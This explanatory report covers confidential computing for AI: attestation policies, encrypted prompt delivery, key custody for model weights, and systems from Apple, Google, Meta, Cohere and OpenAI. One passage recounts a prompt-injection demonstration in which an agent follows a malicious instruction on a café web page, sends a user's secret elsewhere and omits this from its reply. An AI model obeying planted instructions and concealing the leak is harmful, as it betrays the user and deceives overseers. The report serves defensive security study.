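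RAND knew of no such device and judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights, but they did not yet consider it ready for production.

### Hiding the weights from their own owner

A device that cannot output weights would also prevent the AI company from reading them. This would protect the weights from a thief who bribes an engineer or takes over an administrator's account, because the thief can steal only what that person can access.

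The weights normally exist in plaintext during training, before anyone encrypts them for delivery. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest two ways to protect them. The AI company could harden its training servers, encrypt the finished weights and immediately destroy the unencrypted copy. Or it could train the model inside a TEE and encrypt the weights there, so that no unencrypted copy exists outside it. Destroying the copy is simpler, but it leaves the weights exposed until training ends and relies on the company to find every copy.

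Either way, the company has to give up some control over its own model. An executive who could edit the key-release policy or approve new enclave code alone could recover the weights, and so could anyone who took over that executive's account. At level 5, RAND also rules out any backup way to recover a lost key, so the company would lose whatever that key encrypts.

Research also becomes harder. Some interpretability work, which studies how a model produces its answers, needs direct access to the weights. RAND would move that work to the isolated network and let no more than 50 GB of data leave it each month.

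### Which laboratories protect weights this way?

Google's on-premises Gemini is the clearest commercial example. Cohere's encrypted hosting product promises to hide prompts. In October 2026, Sina reported that Cohere planned to add NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal to its Model Vault service, which would give Cohere a way to protect weights on other companies' servers.

Anthropic co-wrote the most detailed public guide to encrypted weight delivery. The guide is a reference design and does not state that Anthropic serves Claude this way. OpenAI's private inference test, announced in November 2026, is about users' data.

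A laboratory that uses several kinds of chip would have to protect its weights on each of them. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter post by elsiejang1, notes that Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, and argues that weights are only as secure as the weakest chip or data centre that holds them. It also says that TPUs do not yet support confidential computing. In Google's Private AI Compute service, this does not expose Gemini's weights to an outside operator, because Google runs the TPUs itself.

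Enclaves used for inference also don't protect copies of the weights kept elsewhere. According to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

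## How can prompts be hidden from both the host and the model owner?

Suppose the hospital wants to hide its notes from both the cloud company and the AI company. The hospital then has to check the enclave before sending the notes, just as the AI company checked an enclave before giving it the key to the weights. The notes must stay encrypted until they are inside the enclave.

Sun and Guzzo (2026), in *Private AI*, a conference talk from TikTok, say that when a model needs server hardware, the provider can typically see its users' prompts. They add that people sending very sensitive data expect something like the end-to-end encryption of a messaging app, where only the two phones can read a message. An AI service can't offer exactly that, because the server has to process the message, but it can come closest by making one of the two "ends" a program in an enclave.

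### Where the encryption ends

In an ordinary service, the hospital's TLS connection ends at a load balancer, a machine that distributes incoming requests among many servers. The load balancer decrypts the note before passing it on, so the AI company can read it even if the model runs in an enclave.

Prompts can leak even when everyone involved is honest. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduces the system that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, gives examples: engineers troubleshooting a load balancer might log thousands of requests, a new software version might record sensitive data by mistake, and an administrator backing up a server during an outage might copy sensitive data along with it.

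A promise of zero data retention does not change how prompts are encrypted. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes this promise to eligible customers, except for images flagged as possible child abuse material. OpenAI is also developing an option to store customers' content under keys that the customers control. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic announced a similar arrangement in September 2026 that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account. Both arrangements protect stored data, but neither restricts who can read a prompt while the model is processing it.

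There are two ways to keep the prompt encrypted until it reaches the enclave. The load balancer can forward the TLS connection without decrypting it, so that the connection ends inside the enclave. Or the hospital can encrypt the prompt for the enclave before sending it over TLS, so that the load balancer removes the TLS layer but still has only ciphertext. Apple and Cohere both use the second method.

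### One note, there and back

With the second method, a note travels as follows.

1. The confidential virtual machine starts and generates a pair of keys, a public key P and a private key S. S never leaves the machine.
2. The hospital's software asks for attestation. The signed statement it receives covers both the machine's measurements and P.
3. The software checks the signature, compares the measurements with approved ones and confirms that the statement is fresh. If a check fails, it stops, and no note has left the hospital.
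4. The software picks a random key k and encrypts the note with it, along with a public key of its own, R, for the reply. It then encrypts k with P.
5. The load balancer forwards the message, which it cannot open.
6. The enclave uses S to recover k, uses k to recover the note and R, and runs the model.
7. The enclave encrypts the finished letter with R. Only the hospital has the matching private key.

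The AI company's front end and the cloud company handle three ciphertexts:

E_k(note, R), E_P(k) and E_R(letter)

The user sends the reply key, R, inside the encrypted part of the message so that the AI company cannot replace it with its own and read the reply. Some protocols instead derive the reply key from the first exchange.

Step 3 also has to rule out old attestations, which is why the hospital's request includes a random number. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Private Processing, Meta's system for AI features in WhatsApp, and found that nothing guaranteed its attestations were fresh. An attacker who had physically extracted a machine's private key could have kept presenting that machine's old attestation and intercepting traffic inside Meta's network. Meta has since fixed this.

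The hospital can leave part of step 3 to an outside verifier, as Cohere's customers do with Intel's. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Intel's service holds the reference values and checks the machine against them when it boots. The hospital then doesn't need to keep its own list of fingerprints, but it relies on Intel's verdict and on the configuration that Cohere registered.

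Apple's version has to work with a large pool of servers, any of which may be busy. The phone encrypts the request once and then encrypts k separately for each of several servers:

E_k(request), E_P₁(k), E_P₂(k), … E_Pₙ(k)

The load balancer can give the request to whichever of these n servers is free. The rest of the pool cannot open it.

Encryption does not hide the size or timing of messages, and Cohere lists both among the risks that remain. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack by Weiss and colleagues on assistants that send each token in its own encrypted packet as it is produced. The size of each packet reveals the length of its token. Using only these lengths, a trained model reconstructed 29% of the responses and inferred the topic of 55%. Those assistants used ordinary encrypted connections, but an enclave that sent its tokens one by one would have the same weakness. The hospital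 could avoid it by waiting for the whole discharge letter, which doesn't need to appear word by word.

### Hiding who sent the note

The AI company can't read the note in step 5, but it can see that the note came from the hospital's network address. An attacker who has broken into one enclave and can recognise the hospital's requests by that address only needs to steer them to that enclave.

Apple tries to prevent this by making its users impossible to single out, a property it calls non-targetability. Its main tool is a relay that a different company operates, using a protocol called Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP). The phone sends its encrypted request to the relay, which removes the phone's address and forwards the rest. Each party then knows something different:

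- The relay knows the sender's address but sees only ciphertext.
- The load balancer sees the ciphertext and a little routing information, such as which model the request needs, but only the relay's address.
- The enclave reads the request but never receives the sender's address.

A patient note may well contain the hospital's name, but only the enclave reads the note. Apple uses two relay companies, Fastly and Cloudflare. The separation holds only if the relay and the provider do not combine their records.

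A provider still needs to know that a request comes from somebody entitled to use the service. Apple handles this with a single-use credential based on RSA blind signatures, which let a company sign a token without seeing it. The signer has a public key (N, e) and a private number d, chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives the number back, modulo N. To have a token x signed, the phone picks a random r and works as follows:

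1. The phone sends x·rᵉ mod N.
2. The signer raises this to the power d and returns xᵈ·r mod N.
3. The phone divides by r, which leaves the signature xᵈ.

Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but for a small example, let N = 33, e = 3, d = 7, x = 5 and r = 2. The phone sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which is 7 modulo 33. The signer returns 7⁷, which is 28 modulo 33. The phone divides this by 2 and gets 14, which is 5⁷ modulo 33. When the phone later presents the token 5 with the signature 14, anyone can confirm that 14³ is 5 modulo 33. The signer saw only 7 and 28, so it can't tell which phone the token belongs to.

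Apple also limits how many servers can decrypt any one request. Suppose a service had 1,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request for 20 of them, chosen without regard to the user. One compromised server could then decrypt about 2% of requests, and the attacker could not choose whose. The load balancer proposes the 20 servers, so it could still favour the compromised one. Apple says the load balancer's choices can be audited statistically for this reason.

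A dishonest service could undo users' anonymity by giving each user a different public key and recognising them by the key they used. The OHTTP standard requires a defence against this, but Trail of Bits found that Meta had not implemented one. Apple defends against it by publishing its keys in a public log, where a key made for one person would stand out.

These protections may add less for the hospital than for an iPhone owner, because Cohere's encrypted product gives each customer dedicated machines, so the machine handling a request already reveals whose request it is. Cohere also uses OHTTP, but mainly to keep the content encrypted past the load balancer. One advantage of dedicated machines is that customers don't share a cache. In a late 2024 audit of 17 commercial AI services, cited by Zhou and colleagues, eight cached prompts and seven of those shared the cache between users. On those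 seven, a user could guess someone else's prompt and confirm the guess from a faster response.

### A public log of approved software

Attestation gives the hospital a fingerprint of the program, but the hospital has to know which fingerprints to accept. If the AI company supplies the list, it could build a version that copies the hospital's notes, add that version's fingerprint to the hospital's list, and show everyone else a version that doesn't copy notes.

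A public log makes it much harder to hide a version made for the hospital alone. The AI company publishes the fingerprint of every version it runs, and clients send data only to machines whose fingerprint is in the log. To receive the hospital's data, such a version would have to appear in the log, where anyone could see it.

The company must not be able to delete an entry afterwards. In the simplest kind of log, each new entry is hashed together with the hash before it:

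h₁ = H(entry₁), h₂ = H(h₁, entry₂), h₃ = H(h₂, entry₃), …

If the company removes the second entry, h₂ and every later hash change, and anyone who kept an old copy of the latest hash will notice. In practice, logs usually arrange the hashes in a tree so that a phone can check one entry without downloading the whole list.

Apple built its log on this principle and publishes the software images as well as their fingerprints. A phone encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish an image after logging its fingerprint, so a harmful version could run for weeks before any outsider could examine it. The log makes eventual discovery likely, which is a strong deterrent for a company that sells privacy, but discovery would not protect notes that had already leaked.

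### The deployed systems

Five large providers have built or are testing systems meant to hide prompts from themselves. The table gives their state in early December 2026.

| System | Machines | Who should be unable to read prompts | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own servers, and Google Cloud servers with Intel CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs | Apple, and Google where it is the host | Software images, the public log and some source code |
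| Google Private AI Compute | Google's servers with its own TPUs | Google | A summary of an outside audit |
| Meta Private Processing | Confidential virtual machines | Meta and WhatsApp | Two detailed outside audits |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Intel or AMD CPUs with NVIDIA GPUs | Cohere and the cloud company | Attestation through Intel, and open-source components |
| OpenAI Private Inference | Not disclosed | OpenAI | Attestation, by a method not yet published |

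Apple gives the most detail about what happens after decryption. Since the program in the enclave can read every request, Apple removed most of the ways the program could pass one on. The servers have no remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose logging, and only a fixed set of operational measurements can leave them. Each server also encrypts its data disk with a random key that it discards at every restart, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

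In June 2026 Apple began running some requests on Google Cloud, including those in which a model uses tools or reasons at length. Google's role goes beyond hosting, because Apple built its new models with technology behind Gemini. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, report that Apple and Google developed an open-source version of the host software for outsiders to inspect.

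Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* includes the host's software in the trusted computing base instead of relying on the confidential virtual machine alone for protection against the host. That software must follow the same rules as the rest of the base, including public inspection and no privileged access. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of all Google hardware in the system. A separate confidential virtual machine, which takes no outside input, holds the keys that decrypt requests. These protections were to be phased in during a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple still runs its own servers in parallel, and that neither company has disclosed which Google Cloud regions are involved.

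Google's own service, Private AI Compute, is much harder to examine. *OpenPcc* (2026), a research design for confidential AI on widely available hardware, criticises it because its code is closed and Google offers no software image to inspect. Outsiders can read the auditor's conclusions but can't repeat the audit.

**Meta** built Private Processing because an ordinary AI service that summarised WhatsApp messages would have given Meta a copy of them. The messages are end-to-end encrypted, so Meta cannot normally read them. Meta has let outsiders examine the system closely enough to find serious faults, which Google has not done for its own. But the faults in freshness and in the relay's keys were in basic parts of Meta's design.

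**Cohere** launched its encrypted service on 16 September 2026 at no extra charge. It is the closest of the five to what the hospital needs, because businesses can buy it and the customer's own software does the checking. The main uncertainty is how often that checking happens. A Cohere director told Kerner that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens on every request or only when the machine boots. A check at boot shows only what the machine loaded then, so the hospital would have to rely on the software to prevent later changes.

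It is also unclear how much of the code outsiders can read. Cohere's documentation describes the software inside the confidential virtual machine as open source, while Kerner reports that publishing the full serving stack is still a plan. Cohere acknowledges that some low-level firmware and virtual-device software from the hardware and cloud companies is closed. Attestation can confirm that these parts are genuine and identify which version is running, but the hospital cannot find out what they do.

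**OpenAI** is the furthest from a finished product. Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026) reports that the company introduced the feature on 29 September, about two months before the pilot began. OpenAI says that prompts and answers stay encrypted outside attested environments that customers can verify. But according to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* (2026), the company has not disclosed how the system works, who is testing it, what it will cost or when it will launch. OpenAI is still acquiring the confidential hardware for a wider release. Its recruitment for the team also mentions ChatGPT and future consumer devices, so the feature may extend beyond businesses.

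### What if the provider does not want to be checked?

In all these systems, the provider chose to offer the protection. Zhou and colleagues found no hardware protection against the provider that customers could adopt on their own, and they regard this dependence on the provider as a decisive limitation of TEEs in hosted AI. The hardware protects customers only from providers willing to be verified, and the providers that most need checking may be the least willing.

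The hospital cannot tell from the model's answers whether somebody has read a note, because copying the note does not change the answer. It can check on its own whether it is getting a cheaper model than it paid for, by comparing a sample of answers with those of the real model, provided that the real model's weights are public. Zhou and colleagues report that one such test detected a range of alterations with a median power of 77.4%, using about ten samples per prompt.

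Providers make their own cooperation a condition of receiving any data. Apple calls its promises "enforceable" because a phone will not send a request to a server that fails attestation. If Apple stopped providing attestation, the feature would stop working, so Apple could not quietly go back to reading prompts. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk from OpenAI, Tetali argues more generally that encryption and attestation can turn assurances about data access into technical guarantees.

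This is a good answer as long as the provider does not also control the check. But Apple writes the phone software that decides whether to send a request. When Apple announced the system, Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) raised a related concern, concluding that attestation would give users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owned the attestation keys. A company that controls those keys could in principle vouch for an untrustworthy server.

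The move to Google Cloud partly addresses this criticism. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple now requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so no single company could falsify it alone. InfoQ reports that Google has brought in DigiCert, a certificate issuer, to provide attestation separate from Google's own. But Apple still has complete control over which software its devices accept. The extra vendors can confirm that the approved software is running, but users still depend on Apple to approve software that is trustworthy.

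The hospital is in a better position than an iPhone owner because it can write or commission the software that sends its notes. It could refuse any version of the AI company's program that its advisers had not examined. The AI company could then withdraw the old version, and the hospital would have to accept the new one or stop using the service.

A data owner could avoid depending on the AI company by renting a confidential virtual machine and running a model with public weights in it, perhaps with an open design like *OpenPcc*. It would still need a cloud company willing to provide the hardware and its attestation.

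## What should each party's attestation policy check?

When the hospital and the AI company both want protection, one enclave has to satisfy two policies. The AI company's policy protects the key to the weights, and the hospital's policy protects its notes. Each has to do its own checking, because it wants to keep its secret from the other as well as from the cloud company.

Suppose the AI company writes the serving program and the cloud company runs it on servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. A build is one finished version of that program, packed with its operating system and settings into a virtual-machine image. Every build has its own measurement.

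### The two policies

The AI company's policy might look like this:

```
RELEASE the weight key only if
    the CPU's signature leads back to Intel's root certificate
    AND Intel has not revoked any certificate in the chain
    AND debug mode is off
    AND the CPU's firmware is at least MINIMUM_VERSION
    AND the measurement is in AI_COMPANY_BUILDS
    AND the GPU's signature leads back to NVIDIA's root certificate
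    AND the GPU's measurements match NVIDIA's reference values
    AND the GPU's confidential mode is on
    AND the CPU and GPU evidence both contain the random number just sent
    AND today is before the policy's expiry date
THEN encrypt the key with the public key in the attestation
ELSE release nothing and record the reason
```

The hospital's policy starts with the same hardware checks, because the notes and the weights end up in the same memory:

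```
SEND the note only if
    all the hardware, freshness and expiry checks above succeed
    AND the measurement is in HOSPITAL_BUILDS
    AND the signed attestation contains the enclave's public key
THEN encrypt the note with that public key
ELSE send nothing

ADD a build to HOSPITAL_BUILDS only if
    its source code is public and produces this measurement
    AND it never writes prompts or outputs to a log
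    AND it can connect only to addresses the hospital has approved
```

People need to check the last three conditions in advance, because attestation identifies a program without showing what it does. Kerner reports that Cohere plans to release its serving software so that independent auditors can do this checking.

Several of the hardware checks are needed because a genuine attestation doesn't prove that a system is secure. A real Intel processor with a known security hole still signs valid reports, and so does an enclave in debug mode. Each party has to raise its minimum firmware version when the chip maker fixes a serious flaw, or its policy will keep accepting chips without the fix. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* includes a sample policy that checks both the CPU's firmware level and the GPU's reference values.

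The random number prevents the reuse of old reports. In NVIDIA's design for confidential virtual machines, the same number must appear in the evidence from the CPU, the GPU and the software inside the machine. An operator then can't combine today's CPU report with a GPU report produced before someone tampered with the GPU.

The hospital may not see the GPU's evidence. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, explain that the confidential virtual machine typically verifies the GPU and then treats it as part of the protected area. In that case, the hospital has to apply its GPU checks through the code, and its list should include only builds that refuse to use a GPU that fails those checks.

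All of these conditions must hold, so one careless exception can defeat the whole policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a KMS rule that accepts decryption requests from somewhere other than the enclave. Whoever controls that source can decrypt the weights without attestation. A safer policy refuses every request that no rule explicitly allows. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, Trustee, the open-source verifier and key broker in NVIDIA's Kubernetes design, denies requests without valid TEE evidence by default. The first test of a new installation succeeds when Trustee refuses a request.

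### What the measurement leaves out

A policy can check the right measurement and still release the key to the wrong program. The company Confidential AI runs its customers' programs on Kubernetes inside confidential virtual machines. Its *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that the attestation covers a whole node (one machine in the cluster) as it was at startup. Programs start later, so different programs on the same node have the same attestation. If the model owner checked only that measurement, any program on the node could fetch the weight key.

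Confidential AI requires proof of a program's identity, including the arguments it starts with, before the key broker releases the key to the model weights. If someone starts the approved program with different arguments, it gets the encrypted weights but no key. The Kubernetes control plane, which decides which program runs where, could identify the program to the KMS instead, but the operator may run the control plane, so the paper assumes its reports might be false.

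The hospital's policy should also check the program's start-up arguments. Many servers have a start-up option that turns on detailed logging without changing the code, so a hospital that checked only the code could unknowingly approve a server with logging on.

The measurement may also not cover network restrictions. Shiina and colleagues point out that a confidential virtual machine does not by itself limit what its software sends over the network or writes to disk. If the restriction is a firewall on the cloud company's host, the company can change it without altering the measurement, whereas any change to a restriction that is part of the build produces a new measurement, which is not on the hospital's list. The restriction also has to be tight, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that lists of permitted destinations can be too broad or go out of date when the enclave program changes.

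A complete ban on outgoing traffic isn't always practical. To check a patient's drugs for interactions, for example, the model might have to query an outside database, and the query would reveal something about the patient. Shiina and colleagues built CORDE for such cases, which lets user data leave the enclave only after a second enclave has recorded the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read.

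In their demonstration, a user told an AI agent a made-up secret and later asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a malicious instruction to send the secret to another address and not mention it, and the agent followed the instruction. Its answer gave only the opening hours, but the log showed that it had sent the secret. On AppWorld, a set of test tasks that often use outside services, the logging increased the time taken by 0.44%.

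Before the hospital sends a note to a service like this, its policy must also check that the enclave is using a log with an approved measurement and the public key the hospital expects. Otherwise the provider could run two logs, both with genuine attestations, record the disclosures in one and show the hospital the other. The log doesn't stop a leak, so for patient notes a hospital might reasonably prefer a build that can't contact outside services.

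### When a flaw turns up in an approved build

The two parties keep separate lists of approved builds, and the lists may differ. Suppose they are:

AI company's list = {4, 5}

Hospital's list = {3, 5}

Builds on both lists = {5}

Only a machine running build 5 can write a discharge letter. One running build 4 can get the weights, but the hospital's software won't send it any notes, and one running build 3 could receive notes but has no model to process them with.

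Now somebody finds a flaw in build 5 that lets whoever controls the host run their own code inside the enclave. The cloud company, or a hacker who has taken over its systems, has a copy of build 5 and can start it at any time. The table shows what such an attacker could get from a newly started machine.

| Who acts | AI company's list | Hospital's list | Builds that can serve | Secrets exposed through build 5 |
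|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4, 5 | 3, 5 | 5 | Weights and notes |
| Only the AI company removes build 5 | 4 | 3, 5 | None | Notes |
| Only the hospital removes build 5 | 4, 5 | 3 | None | Weights |
| Both remove build 5 | 4 | 3 | None | Neither |
| Both remove build 5 and approve build 6 | 4, 6 | 3, 6 | 6 | Neither |

In the second row, the attacker can still get the note even though build 5 can no longer get the weights and so can't provide a service. The hospital's software receives a genuine attestation for a build on its list and sends the note, without detecting that the weights are missing. The attacker has the note before the hospital can notice that no letter has come back.

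In the third row, the attacker doesn't need the hospital. The attacker starts build 5, lets it request the weight key in the normal way, and uses the flaw to copy the weights.

So each party has to act on its own list. The service needs a build that both have approved, but a flaw in any build on a party's list could expose that party's secret, even if the other party would never use that build. The AI company doesn't need build 4 to serve this hospital, yet a flaw in it would expose the weights. The company should keep build 4 on its list only if other customers still use it.

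This is also why an old build is dangerous long after everyone has stopped using it. Suppose the AI company releases build 6 to fix the flaw in build 5, moves its customers over and forgets to take build 5 off its list. The service works normally, so nobody notices the mistake. An attacker can then start build 5 and use its flaw to run code that can decrypt the weights, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. Every check in the policy succeeds because the signature is genuine, the hardware is sound and the measurement is on the list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend recording each use of the KMS to decrypt the weights. Someone reviewing those records would see a request from a build that should no longer be running.

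Taking build 5 off the list only prevents new releases of the key. Machines already running build 5 keep the weights in memory until they shut down. The AI company also has to ask the operator to stop those machines, and a hostile operator could ignore the request. Some systems therefore make a running enclave renew its permission at intervals.

Once both parties have removed build 5, they have no approved build in common and the service stops. The quickest way to restore it would be for the hospital to approve the AI company's older build, build 4, or for the AI company to approve the hospital's, build 3. This is safe only if the older build doesn't have the same flaw or another one that build 5 fixed. Otherwise they have to wait for build 6, and the hospital's doctors write discharge letters by hand while its advisers examine the new code.

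If the hospital leaves build 5 on its list until then, only the honesty of the cloud company's staff and the security of their accounts protect its notes from this flaw, as they would without an enclave. When the operator can exploit a flaw, I expect a careful hospital to accept the interruption.

The hospital also has to find out about the flaw. The AI company wrote the program and will often know first, but if it removes build 5 from its own list without saying so, the hospital sees only that the service has stopped working. The AI company should therefore announce withdrawn builds as well as new ones. A public log of approved software isn't enough to show which builds have been withdrawn, because nobody can delete its entries and it still contains every flawed build the company has released. The hospital's software also needs a separate list of current builds, or an expiry date for each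 entry.

### Who sets the reference values and who runs the verifier?

Both policies depend on reference values. Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation* explains that the software's automated build process typically generates them, so the party that makes a build usually has them first. The AI company can therefore give the hospital a measurement with each build, but the hospital should add it to its list only after its own review.

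In practice the work may be divided further. According to NVIDIA's description of its Kubernetes design, the model owner defines the approved measurements and the key-release authority holds the reference values, but the supplier of the confidential-computing software and the platform operator register them. These values cover the virtual machine, the program, the GPU and the environment around them. Having the operator register values is convenient because it knows what firmware its servers have, but it is safe only if the model owner must approve them. Otherwise the operator could alter the program, register the new measurement and obtain the key.

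Publishing the list is one way to discourage such changes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes this for an agency that assesses grant applications with AI. The agency signs a list of approved hashes when it adopts its policy and puts the list in a public log, so it can't later change what counted as the correct configuration. An independent party, such as an audit authority, runs the verifier.

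The hospital and the AI company could each write their own verifier, but this is harder than it looks in the pseudocode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a KMS validates the signature incorrectly, an attacker could replace the enclave's software and still pass the check. Both parties may do better with an outside specialist. Intel describes its combined check with NVIDIA as the work of two independent verifiers. NVIDIA has validated a setup in which software from the security company Fortanix handles attestation and releases the model key.

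The operator is a convenient choice for either of the two jobs because it already runs everything else. NVIDIA's sample configuration allows the verifier to run inside or outside the operator's cluster. The table shows what each party gives up by giving the operator either job.

| Job handed to the operator | What the AI company loses | What the hospital loses |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the reference values | Control over which program gets the weights. The operator could approve one that copies them. | Control over which program gets the notes. The operator could approve one that logs them. |
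| Running the verifier | Any assurance that an enclave exists. The operator could report a pass for an ordinary machine and obtain the key. | Any assurance that an enclave exists. The operator could report a pass for an ordinary machine and read the notes. |

Relying on the operator's verifier is worse, because a party then receives only a verdict. A party that runs its own verifier still knows that the hardware is genuine and can spot a measurement it has never seen before. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) likewise states that attestation does not protect against an AI provider that controls the whole attestation system.

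There are two partial remedies. The hospital can ask for the signed evidence as well as the verdict and have someone else check the evidence. Or the verifier can run in its own enclave, as Confidential AI's key broker does, so that each party can attest the verifier before relying on it. With the second remedy, someone other than the operator still has to attest the verifier.

If the servers are in the hospital's basement, the hospital is the operator. It can run the verifier for its own notes without losing any protection. But if it also controlled the AI company's verifier, the party the company wants to protect its model from would decide whether to release the key.

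### The Weight Custody Manifest

The policies above are sketches, and each company currently writes its own in whatever form its KMS accepts. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed open standard for the model owner's side that is still a developer preview. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OPAQUE designed it for AI companies whose customers insist on running models on infrastructure they control.

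The manifest is a signed file that ties a particular set of weights to the conditions for unlocking them. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, the manifest identifies the weights, lists the approved measurements of the serving program and specifies what hardware evidence a machine must produce. The builder (here the AI company) and the custodian, which runs the key-release service, both sign it.

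When a machine asks for the key, the custodian's key broker runs the usual exchange, with a fresh random challenge and a temporary public key. The broker accepts only the manifest it fixed in advance. Otherwise, an attacker could write a manifest that approves a malicious program, sign it with their own keys and present it with the request.

Siddique tested how the broker responds to a changed program. The first request contained an approved measurement, and the broker released the key. The second contained a different measurement, as if someone had modified the program. The manifest was the same and the challenge was fresh, but the broker rejected the request and reported that the measurement was not in the accepted set. This corresponds to failing one of the ten lines in the AI company's policy above.

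The test shows that the decision logic works, but it did not use protected hardware. According to Pogorelec, the public demonstration runs the broker and the requesting program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder for the key. The standard's 91 public tests also use made-up root certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud, but an AI company would still need to test the machines it planned to use.

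The standard also covers enclaves that already hold the key when a flaw is found. A running enclave must renew its authorisation at set intervals or stop serving and wipe the key. If the AI company withdrew build 5, uncompromised machines running it would stop at their next renewal. But the enclave's own software does the wiping, and an attacker who had already used the flaw to take control could copy the weights first. The Agentic AI Foundation's article also cautions that a change of state in the Python code does not prove that a real machine has erased the key from its memory.

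The manifest doesn't cover most of what the hospital needs to check. Siddique told Pogorelec that it "protects the model from the customer", so the hospital would need its own policy to protect its notes. If the hospital acted as custodian, it could refuse to sign any manifest that listed a build it hadn't approved, and the manifest would then record both parties' decisions. But the hospital would also be running the service that releases the AI company's key.

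## Who should hold the keys?

A KMS applies the AI company's attestation policy, so an administrator who can edit that policy can add a line that releases the weight key to their own laptop. The enclave and its attestation would still work correctly, but the administrator could get the key without defeating either.

### Why editing the policy amounts to reading the secret

Amazon's KMS distinguishes key users, who can encrypt and decrypt with a key, from key administrators, who can only manage it. But AWS's *Default key policy* warns that key administrators can change the key's policy to give themselves or anyone else the permissions they lack. If a company creates a key through the API without writing a policy, the default policy lets the company's AWS account administrators grant every permission on that key.

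Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a possible attack in which someone takes over the AI company's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage and looks up which key protects them. The attacker then needs only one edit to the key's policy to get permission to decrypt the weights. So anyone who can change the policy, or who can take over or create an administrator's account, can also read the weights.

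Companies can watch for such edits. Elastic's *AWS KMS Key Policy Updated via PutKeyPolicy* (2026), a rule for security-monitoring software, flags every successful change to a key policy. But the flag comes after the change, and the attacker needs only one request to the KMS to obtain the data key, which they still have if the company restores the old policy.

Microsoft's Azure offers a stricter option that lets a key's owner mark the release policy as immutable, after which nobody can change it, according to *KeyReleasePolicy interface*, a page of its programming reference. This prevents an intruder from adding a malicious build, but also prevents the AI company from removing a flawed one. To withdraw build 5, the company would have to create a new key with a new policy, encrypt the data key again and delete the old key.

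An immutable policy can also be too loose from the start. The sample policy in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* requires an AMD confidential virtual machine that meets Azure's rules, but doesn't specify which program the machine must run. Anyone with ordinary permission to request the key could start such a machine with their own software and receive the key.

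### Three places for the weight key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the KMS that protects the weights.

| Where the KMS runs | Who could decrypt the weights | What a compromised administrator account allows | Engineering cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own service | The AI company's administrators and the cloud company | Editing the policy and decrypting | Low, because the service exists and may already support enclaves |
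| The AI company's machines | The AI company's administrators | With a cloud account, no policy edits. With an account on the KMS itself, decrypting | High: a secure KMS, correct attestation checks and a protected link to the cloud |
| Inside the TEE | The approved program, and so anyone who can get a different program approved | Shutting the enclave down, which may destroy the key | Highest, because the key also has to survive restarts |

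The cloud company's key management service is the most convenient option, but the company has physical and network access to it and could bypass the service's policies. AWS also tells customers who have locked themselves out of a key to contact support, which suggests that AWS can change who controls a key. An AI company that accepts these risks has little reason to hide its weights from the cloud company.

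Some cloud companies try to remove their own access to customers' keys. Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM* describes a service that gives each customer three hardware security modules in separate racks. The program that controls them runs in Intel enclaves, and Microsoft says its staff can't read the keys even with physical access to the machines. But Microsoft writes that program, and the enclaves share secrets with other enclaves whose code carries the service's signature. One Microsoft team controls the signing key, so customers have to trust that team to sign only honest code. The customer's administrators set the access policies, so an attacker could still use one of their accounts.

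**A KMS on the AI company's machines** removes the risk that an attacker will edit the policy, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. This holds for an attacker who has taken over the cloud account, but someone at the AI company still administers the KMS.

A second release policy can help protect a model's key. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report from the US standards institute NIST, describes a prototype in which an enclave requests the key from a key broker, which requests it from a separate KMS. The broker and the KMS each apply their own policy, so an attacker who edits the broker's policy may still fail to satisfy the KMS's. However, the KMS gives the key to the broker, which re-encrypts it for the enclave, so someone who controls the broker's software could wait for an honest request and copy the key.

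Running the broker in its own enclave, as Confidential AI does, protects the key from whoever operates the broker's host. The AI company still supplies the key and can keep a copy.

**A KMS inside the TEE** generates the key there and never releases it, as RAND's top two security levels require. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping one enclave permanently running, with the key in its encrypted memory. A power cut would destroy that key, so a practical system would need several such enclaves. Microsoft's service similarly keeps its own secrets on three instances. When one fails, a replacement proves its identity by attestation and receives the secrets from a surviving instance.

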